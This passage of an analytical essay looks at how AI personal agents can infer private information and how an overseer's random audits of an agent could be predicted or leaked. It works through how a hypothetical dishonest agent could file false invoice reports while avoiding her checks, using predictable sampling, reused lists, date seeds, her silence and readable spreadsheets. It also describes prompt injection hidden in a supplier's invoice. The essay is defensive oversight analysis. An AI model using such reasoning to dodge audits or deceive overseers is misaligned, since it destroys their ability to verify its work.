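Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and found 43 people whom a model named consistently across repeated runs. Nobody had confirmed these identities either, so Wen and Li created 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people, who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. Human judges could not distinguish 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones. Wen and Li then tested 15 combinations of models and settings, with explicit instructions to identify the interviewee.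 The five best combinations named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews.

Most failures happened because the search didn't find the person. The most successful searcher retrieved the right name for 53% of interviews. When the right name appeared in a search result, the models identified the person 91% of the time, and when they still chose wrongly, they usually named another real person. Professors, whose work is easy to look up, were much easier to identify than actors. All 822 people had a public presence online, so the results don't show how often the models could identify people in the general population.

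### What a model brings from training

An agent without web search still has whatever it learned in training, which can include conclusions that don't appear in any single document. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although none of the training examples included its name.

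Wen and Li measured how much knowledge from training helps with re-identification. Without web search, three recent open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, still identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-4.1 mini. When Kimi K3 could search, it searched for the right name in 184 interviews before the results could have supplied it, and in 166 of those the name was in its first query. The experiment doesn't show whether the models recalled these people from a single page or combined information from several.

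Restricting an agent's access to files doesn't remove what it learned in training. If an overseer has published an article about how she samples invoices, or if her company's audit manual is online, the agent may know her method before it opens any files. But it can't have learned in training which invoices she draws at random today.

### How well removing the traces works

The usual defense is to mask names, places and dates. Staab and colleagues did this with a commercial tool from Microsoft and asked GPT-4 to guess again. It still guessed location with 55% accuracy, down from 86%, although the tool was supposed to remove every mention of a place. The next table sorts the results by how hard the labelers found each detail to infer.

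| Difficulty for a human reader | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on masked text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85% | 44% |
| 2 | 78% | 59% |
| 3 | 78% | 64% |
| 4 | 84% | 53% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69% | 62% |

Masking worked best on the easiest details, which people tend to state outright. It did little to hide details that a reader has to infer from slang or context. Level 4 details were an exception because many of them depended on looking up a name, such as the name of a local event, which masking had removed.

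Wen and Li compared several defenses on 143 of their interviews. They chose interviews that at least one model had solved, so the starting rate is high.

| Defense | Average share of interviewees identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Masking names and similar items | 62% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 46% |
| Redacting phrases that had helped earlier attacks | 35% |
| Replacing details with plausible false ones | 34% |
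| Instructing the model not to identify anyone | 22% |

False details worked well on average, but some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. False details would also be a bad choice for an overseer, because an agent that works from false data makes mistakes.

The instruction in the last row protected people less than its low figure suggests. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro never named the right person, but that person's name still appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. The instruction changed what the model reported more than what it found. Similarly, an agent told not to guess its overseer's plans may never mention them even though it has read them.

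Other experiments found much better protection. Zhou and colleagues gave two models the prompts that their minimization search had produced and asked the models to restore the missing details. Depending on the dataset, the models recovered 2.7% to 7.7% of the redacted details and 5.6% to 14.9% of those made more general. In the WildChat prompts, the models' first guess at an occupation was right 85% of the time with the original text and 8% of the time with the minimized text. For names, the rate fell from 90% to zero.

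The task was hard for these attackers because they had to give the exact original wording, saw only a single message, and couldn't search the web. Both models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, date from 2024. The results are good evidence that most private details can be removed from a short prompt without leaving obvious clues to what they were. They are weaker evidence about what a current agent could infer by comparing the prompt with a year of email.

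Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, had a language model rewrite text to remove clues that the writer's message didn't need. On Reddit-style texts, this cut an attacking model's accuracy at guessing personal details from 65% to 35%, and it preserved the text better than four other methods. Accuracy on location fell from 59% to 10%, but on income it stayed at about 74%, and on sex it fell only from 89% to 73%. Some correct guesses can be luck, since a random guess between two sexes is right about half the time. On a second dataset, an older method protected people better but changed the text more.

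Personal details seem much harder to protect in longer texts. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 675 documents, comparing court judgments with online posts about a fifteenth of their length. In the judgments, one masking tool removed 99.7% of direct identifiers such as names, but protected only 33% of personal details from a model trying to infer them. The best method protected 87% of the details in the short posts and 68% in the judgments. The judgments also mentioned more people, and a method designed to protect one of them often left the others more exposed. An overseer's mailbox is more like a long court file than a short post. Even if she removes every message in which she mentions a planned visit to a warehouse, a model may infer the visit from a colleague's request for a parking space.

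### Facts that leave traces and choices that don't

Information theory gives a limit on what any agent can infer. Let S be what the overseer wants to keep secret and D everything the agent can see, including what it learned in training. The entropy H(S) measures the agent's uncertainty about S in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information

I(S;D) = H(S) − H(S|D)

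is the average amount by which D reduces this uncertainty if the agent reasons perfectly. A better model can come closer to this limit, but no amount of reasoning about the same data can exceed it.

Take the supplier that ships 80 crates in place of 100 three times in ten. Before the agent looks for clues, its uncertainty about whether a delivery was short is 0.88 bits. Now suppose the warehouse places an extra order within a week of 80% of short deliveries and 10% of complete ones. If the agent finds such an order, the probability that the delivery was short rises from 30% to

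(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%.

On average, knowing whether there was an extra order gives the agent 0.35 of the 0.88 bits. A weak model may overlook the connection and gain nothing, while a stronger one may also find a change in the stock figures or an apology from the supplier. The overseer's private fact becomes less useful as the agent gets more data and becomes better at using it. She can delay this by limiting the agent's data, but she can't easily know which traces remain.

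Her random choice of 20 invoices out of 200 behaves differently. The number of possible choices is

C(200,20) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷,

and since all of them are equally likely, the agent's uncertainty is log₂ of this number, or about 90 bits. If the draw is independent of everything the agent can see, the mutual information is zero, and all 90 bits remain however well the agent reasons. If it names 20 invoices as its best guess, it will hit two of her picks on average, which is what a child pointing at the list would achieve. If it files 10 false reports, her chance of finding at least one is 66% wherever it puts them.

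Only a leak can change this. If the agent sees half of her list in a shared spreadsheet, its uncertainty falls to log₂ C(190,10), or about 54 bits. The agent has gained about 37 bits that it could not have inferred, and her chance of finding at least one of the 10 false reports falls to 43%.

### How an overseer's choices become predictable

The 90 bits depend on a truly random draw, but people often choose in other ways. The next table assumes that the agent has worked out the overseer's method, for instance from a year of her corrections, and makes none of its 10 false reports about the invoices she is most likely to check.

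| How she chooses 20 of 200 invoices | Uncertainty about her list | Chance that she finds a false report |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 at random | 90 bits | 66% |
| 20 at random from the 100 largest | 69 bits | 0% |
| The 10 largest, and 10 of the rest at random | 54 bits | 43% |
| The 20 largest | 0 bits | 0% |

Always opening the ten largest invoices is as bad for her as leaking half of her list. The second row also shows why she shouldn't rely on the number of bits alone. The agent can avoid her checks by putting every false report among the 100 smallest invoices, even though it can't guess which of the 100 largest she will open.

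A computer's draw can be predictable too. Many programs produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same list. If she uses the date as the seed, there are only 365 possible lists in a year, or about 8.5 bits. An agent that knows which program she uses could produce the right list itself.

Even if she draws the sample well, she may also reveal part of it by asking for the delivery note for invoice 143 before the agent has filed its report on that invoice. She could ask for all 200 notes instead, or wait until the agent has filed all its reports.

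Reusing a random sample does more damage. Suppose each of the 200 suppliers sends one invoice a month, and the overseer picks 20 suppliers at random in January and checks the same 20 all year. If she sends one correction a month, each about a different supplier, the agent can identify 10 of the 20 after ten months. If it then files 10 false reports and avoids those suppliers, her chance of catching at least one falls from 66% to 43%, the same as if someone had leaked half of her list.

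A fixed rotation has a similar weakness. If she checks 20 new suppliers each month until she has covered all 200, an agent that knows which ones she has already checked can lie about them without being caught until the next round starts. By the tenth month, it also knows which 20 she will check.

Even her silence can be informative, because the agent knows which of its reports are false. Suppose it files false reports about 10 suppliers in January and hears nothing. If she reliably corrects what she finds, it can conclude that none of the 10 is on her list. With a fixed list, it can then repeat the same 10 lies every month without risk, so its chance of escaping detection for the whole year is the same as for January alone, about 34%. If she makes a fresh draw every month, January's silence says nothing about February, and the chance that it gets through all twelve months is

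0.34¹² ≈ 0.000002,

or about one in 420,000.

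## Always-on personal agents and the competition for access

An agent can't guess which checks an overseer has chosen at random, but it can read the list if it has access to where the overseer keeps it. In 2026, four large AI companies introduced personal agents that can open much of their users' data, including mailboxes, calendars, files and past chats. These agents run on the companies' computers, keep working when the user is away, and look for useful tasks without waiting for a request. Often the user is also the overseer, because no one else checks the agent's work.

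### Four agents and what they can open

Google describes its agent, Gemini Spark, in *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the preview of Claude Duet to 21 October, and Reuters and The Indian Express covered Duet in more detail. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports OpenAI's statements about Dots, and EURweb's *Meta's Muse AI Takes Off* reports Meta's statements about Muse. The table shows each agent at launch, except Spark, whose details date from October.

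| Agent | First release in 2026 | What it can connect to | What it does in the background | When it asks for approval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark | Late May, US subscribers to the top plan | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and several outside apps | Runs scheduled tasks | Before messages, purchases, web forms and changes to data | Google |
| Muse | 8 September, US | Email, calendar, Instagram and other services | Continues tasks after the user closes the app | Before critical actions such as purchases and messages | EURweb |
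| Dots | 29 September, higher-priced plans | More than 4,000 apps | Looks for useful work through read-only connections | According to built-in rules and the user's own | Engadget |
| Claude Duet | 21 October, US waiting list | More than 6,000 apps | Checks accounts every few hours and writes a morning briefing | Before messages, payments and other sensitive actions | Reuters, The Indian Express |

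The companies have kept adding connections. According to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), Spark gained access on 29 June to the user's notes, task lists and any outside app she connects herself. It gained access to Dropbox on 7 July, and a week later it could edit documents that she shares with other people. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that Dots could use more than 10,000 plugins by December, though that count may not be comparable with the 4,000 apps at launch.

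Some of the agents can also use information that an older product has stored about the user. Dots draw on past conversations with ChatGPT and with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Spark can use Gemini chats and Personal Intelligence, a feature that draws on the user's other Google apps. Anthropic tells users that Duet "carries over your memory, skills, and connected apps from your Claude account", according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. If an overseer discussed her sampling plan with Claude in August, Duet may therefore have access to what she said, even though it launched two months later.

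How often this happens depends on default settings. In August 2026, Anthropic had memory on by default for individual plans and off by default for companies' plans, so a freelancer who checks her own agent is more exposed than an employee. Meta trains its models on users' conversations unless they switch this off, according to an independent guide to Muse cited in International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Meta Muse, the AI Agent*. A Meta executive said that the company first removes "critical personally identifying information". That protects a user's privacy, but it could leave in a remark that she always opens the ten largest invoices, because the remark doesn't identify anybody.

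### Why access sells

OpenAI promoted Dots with the story of a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. His Dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. To notice the missing invoice, it had to look through records of his work that he hadn't asked it to examine.

This is a problem for data minimization, because an agent that looks for forgotten work has no task until it finds one. Nobody can say in advance which emails it will need, and each extra account gives it another place to find something useful. The measured losses in performance from withholding data come from tasks that someone had already defined, so they don't show how much a proactive agent would lose. An overseer could measure this by disconnecting one account for a month and counting how many fewer useful suggestions the agent makes.

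It is also easier to grant an agent broad access than to limit it to one service. Google lists Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs and four other Workspace services as a single connection. If an overseer connects it so that Spark can find a free hour in her calendar, she also gives Spark access to her Drive, including the spreadsheet of invoices she has chosen to check.

### Why separate devices don't help

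People often keep work and private life apart by using an office laptop and a personal phone. This limits what a program can read if it has access only to the device it runs on. A personal agent runs on a remote computer and connects to accounts, so using separate devices doesn't limit what it can read. If the overseer connects her work mailbox so that the agent can file invoices, and her private calendar so that it can book her holidays, the agent can read both.

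The agents can also access users' devices. When Spark uses the Chrome browser on a user's computer, it can open every site she is signed into. A user can let a Dot control her own PC. OpenAI says Dots carry context across every surface where people can talk to them.

The risk grows with the number of accounts. Suppose each account has a 5% chance of containing a trace of the overseer's list, independently of the others. With m accounts connected, the chance that the agent can find at least one trace is

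1 − 0.95ᵐ,

which is 23% for five accounts and 64% for twenty.

Under Brewer and Nash's rule, an agent with one memory counts as one reader, no matter how many devices the overseer owns. The overseer could instead run two agents under separate logins, one for work and one for private life, with no shared accounts or memory. A second Dot under the same login might not be enough, because Dots draw on the user's past conversations.

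Other people can also break the separation. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reported in December that OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses, so users can copy them into a thread for context. A colleague who copies the Dot into a discussion of next month's audit would reveal to it what the overseer had withheld.

### Competition as a game between two firms

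Companies may broaden their agents' access even if they would all prefer that nobody did. In a simple model, two firms each choose between restrained and broad access for their agents. If both make the same choice, each earns 5 from its customers. If only one offers broad access, it wins customers worth s from the other. Broad access also costs a firm c in security failures, lost trust and legal work. The next table uses illustrative values of s = 3 and c = 1.

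| | B restrains access | B offers broad access |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains access | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 2, B earns 7 |
| A offers broad access | A earns 7, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If B restrains, A earns 7 with broad access and 5 without it. If B offers broad access, A earns 4 by matching it and 2 by holding back. Broad access is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both end up with 4 although mutual restraint would have given them 5. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here whenever

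s > c > 0.

If c rises above s, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does.

Firms that compete month after month can sometimes sustain restraint without an agreement, because each knows that the other will retaliate. Suppose a firm values next month's profit at δ times this month's, and a single breach ends restraint for good. Restraint then pays if

δ ≥ 1 − c/s,

or two-thirds in the example. But the real market has more than two firms, and a newcomer has little to lose from starting a race. One startup with a personal agent, Instinct, raised $1 billion in its latest funding round, according to The Indian Express.

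### What the launches and adoption figures show

The timing of the companies' moves is consistent with a race. Muse became the top free iPhone app in the United States on 18 September, and OpenAI launched Dots 11 days later. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) treats Muse as OpenAI's target. In October, Anthropic announced that its $20 plan would include Duet, while Dots still required a plan costing at least $100 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan at no extra charge.

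But the dates also fit a simpler explanation, that models became capable and cheap enough for this work at about the same time. OpenAI can't have built Dots in the 11 days after Muse reached the top of the chart, and Google had announced Spark in May. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave computing costs as one reason for the limited first release, and that OpenAI credits the December expansion to greater efficiency. Costs also explain one of Duet's apparent restraints. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* quotes Anthropic as saying that Duet checks accounts every few hours because checking nonstop would use up customers' limits much faster. This kind of restraint is likely to loosen as computing gets cheaper.

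Muse's early numbers probably encouraged its rivals. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated 730,000 downloads in the first five days and 3.4 million in under three weeks, according to International Business Times' *Meta's Muse AI Agent Tops 3.4 Million Downloads and Hits No. 1*. Meta's shares rose more than 10% in a day. But the download figures don't show how many people connected a mailbox or kept using the agent, or whether Muse succeeded because of its broad access or because of its free plan and simple interface.

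Surveys suggest that many people want agents to have less access to some kinds of data. Around the time of the launch, the investment bank Oppenheimer asked 1,500 American consumers whom they would trust with their passwords. Thirty percent would trust Google, 16% ChatGPT and 8% Meta, while 58% would not share passwords with any AI agent. These results are consistent with Muse's popularity, since 8% of the more than 260 million adults in the United States would be over 20 million people, about six times the number of downloads.

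The survey asked about passwords, not calendars or email, and firms may face a different game for each kind of data. If access to passwords drives away more customers than it attracts, s is negative and both firms do best to refuse it. The firms will still compete for access to calendars if it attracts many customers and worries few.

### Where the companies hold back

Companies are not simply racing to give their personal agents access to everything, since three competitors have limited access to passwords. Duet never directly sees passwords or sign-in tokens, according to Anthropic, and it may not trade stocks or move money between accounts even if the user approves. It shares information about health or personal finances only when the user explicitly tells it to. OpenAI says that Dots can sign in with saved passwords without exposing them to the model, and Meta makes a similar claim for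 Muse.

Google launched Personal Intelligence in January 2026 with connections to other apps off by default. In *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), Google promised that users would decide whether to turn Spark on and which apps to connect. Requiring users to opt in slows the spread of access but doesn't narrow the agent's access to the data of those who do, and people who want a proactive agent have good reason to opt in.

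Firms can also restrict what an agent does while expanding what it can read. Anthropic previewed Duet with a ban on transfers. Two weeks later, on 5 November, it began letting US subscribers link bank, credit card and investment accounts to Claude. Anthropic's release notes don't make clear whether Duet can use those links.

Outside companies can also block access. Around 20 September, Amazon blocked Muse from its shopping site. In the Los Angeles Times' *Meta's viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you* (2026), Amazon said that it had not authorized the agent and alleged that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials without identifying itself as an AI. Meta's launch announcement had said that credentials go into secure storage and that Muse can't see them. Financial Express' *Meta Muse* (2026) adds Meta's claim that the storage is encrypted and the agent can't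 read it directly.

In the game, a block like this raises c, because an agent that can't shop at Amazon is less useful to its customers. Amazon also had a commercial interest in the block, since a shop that deals with agents loses some control over how customers see its products. Amazon's chief executive has said the company is talking to other firms that want to run shopping agents, so the block may be a step in a negotiation. Shopify, Walmart, Sephora and Best Buy chose to work with Muse, and a few deals of this kind would lower c again.

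The block has a side effect that could help an overseer. If Muse can't open a user's Amazon account, the user has a record of her orders that the agent can neither read nor alter. If the agent reports that she spent $400 on office supplies in September, she can check that figure against her order history. But if Amazon emails her a receipt for each order and Muse reads her mailbox, it has the same figures she does.

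### Limits that protect an audit

Most safeguards that companies advertise restrict what the agent can do or what outsiders can steal, but an overseer's informational advantage over the agent depends on what the agent can read.

| Limit | Main benefit | Effect on the overseer's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model can't see passwords | Makes credentials harder to steal | None, because the agent can still read the account once it has signed in |
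| Read-only background research | Prevents unwanted messages and changes | None, because reading is enough to find her list |
| Approval before messages and payments | Prevents unwanted actions | Adds a check that the agent knows is coming |
| Ban on trades and transfers | Prevents large losses | None |
| Health and beliefs left out of memory | Protects privacy | Little, because a sampling plan is neither |
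| An account left unconnected | Protects privacy and security | Hides her list and private facts, if they leave no traces elsewhere |
| A list of the files the agent opened | Gives the user a record | Shows whether the agent opened her list |

Requiring approval is a form of oversight that helps prevent rash actions, but the agent knows which actions need approval and so knows when it will be checked. A request also shows the overseer only what the agent proposes. A request to pay for the 100 crates would look correct unless she knew that only 80 had arrived. Anthropic also has a classifier, a model that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, approve many of Duet's actions, so a person doesn't see them all.

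Safeguards against outsiders help protect an audit when the overseer is auditing an outsider. Google warns that a website or email can contain hidden instructions that mislead Spark into sending private information elsewhere. A dishonest supplier could hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to email it the list of deliveries that the overseer plans to count. If the agent had to ask for approval before sending the email, the overseer would have a chance to stop it. Requiring approval wouldn't help against false reports from the agent itself, because the agent has already read the list.

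The last two limits in the table are the most useful to her, and they work best together. Spark shows the steps of each task and the files it read or updated. If the spreadsheet with her 20 picks appears among them, she knows to throw the picks away and draw again somewhere the agent can't look. Without that record, she would go on making 20 checks that might have lost their value. She needs a list of everything the agent has opened since she made the draw, not just a view of its current work.

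Customers can usually see a stolen password or an unwanted purchase, and they may leave the company responsible. They can't easily see that a check has stopped working, just as the PCAOB suspected nothing until KPMG reported the leak. The loss of auditing power therefore adds little to c in the game. Competition may improve password protection each year while giving companies little reason to protect an overseer's list. Businesses that audit their agents could change this by asking for separate memories and complete reading logs before they buy.

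### Data protection law as a counterforce

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires every company it covers to practice data minimization. Article 5(1)(c) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purposes of the processing. British law contains the same principle. This requirement could deter all firms from seeking broad access at once, so that none would lose customers by seeking less.

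How much data minimization demands of a personal agent depends on the agent's purpose. A company would struggle to justify reading its user's holiday photographs to file invoices, but almost anything might be necessary if the purpose is to help with whatever needs attention. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, raised this concern in its January 2026 report on agentic AI. The risks it lists include companies defining purposes too broadly, to allow for open-ended tasks, and agents processing more personal information than their instructions require.

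The law may already have affected where people can get these agents. In October 2026, Google offered Spark wherever its Gemini apps were available except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. Dots reached Europe and the UK on 2 December, about nine weeks after their American launch. Neither company has cited the GDPR as a reason in its product announcements, and computing costs or other European rules could also explain the exclusions and the delay. By releasing Dots in Europe, OpenAI has at least shown that it considers an always-on agent with broad access compatible with European law.

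Even strict enforcement of the GDPR would cover only part of what an overseer needs, because the law protects information about people. The overseer's decision to check invoice 143 may not count as personal data when it appears only as a number in a spreadsheet, so a company could comply fully while its agent reads that spreadsheet every night.

### Logs that an overseer needs and deletion removes

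Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection law, provide otherwise.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, an agent that files invoices or books travel is unlikely to count as high-risk, though one that screens job applicants would. For most work people give to personal agents, an overseer has to rely on whatever records the company chooses to offer.

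Deleting data for privacy can destroy those records. Spark saves files on a remote computer when it runs code, and Google suggests deleting this data after sensitive sessions. Suppose Spark wrote a short program to add up the month's invoices that skipped every invoice in a foreign currency. If the overseer deletes the remote files before checking, she may have only the wrong total and no way to see how the agent reached it. When a user turns Spark off, Google deletes the remote browser and code data but keeps the tasks, their threads and the finished files. This suits an audit fairly well because it removes the agent's saved sign-ins and leaves most of the record, but it would also delete the invoice program.

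Users can ask a Dot not to use certain information but can't delete individual memories, Engadget reported in December. To clear what it has retained, they have to delete the whole Dot, and even then ChatGPT's separately saved chats and memories remain. An overseer who finds that her Dot has learned which suppliers she checks must either leave that knowledge in place or erase everything the Dot has learned about the job. Claude users, by contrast, have been able to edit or delete individual memories since August.

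Short retention periods can do similar harm automatically. If an overseer audits her agent once a quarter and the provider keeps logs for 30 days, she can trace the agent's steps for only about a third of the work. The GDPR doesn't mandate such short periods. It limits storage to what is needed for the purpose, but it also requires companies to be able to show that they comply, which is hard without records. A company that names auditing as a purpose and sets a fixed period for it can keep the logs until the audit is over, provided it stores them where the agent can't read them.
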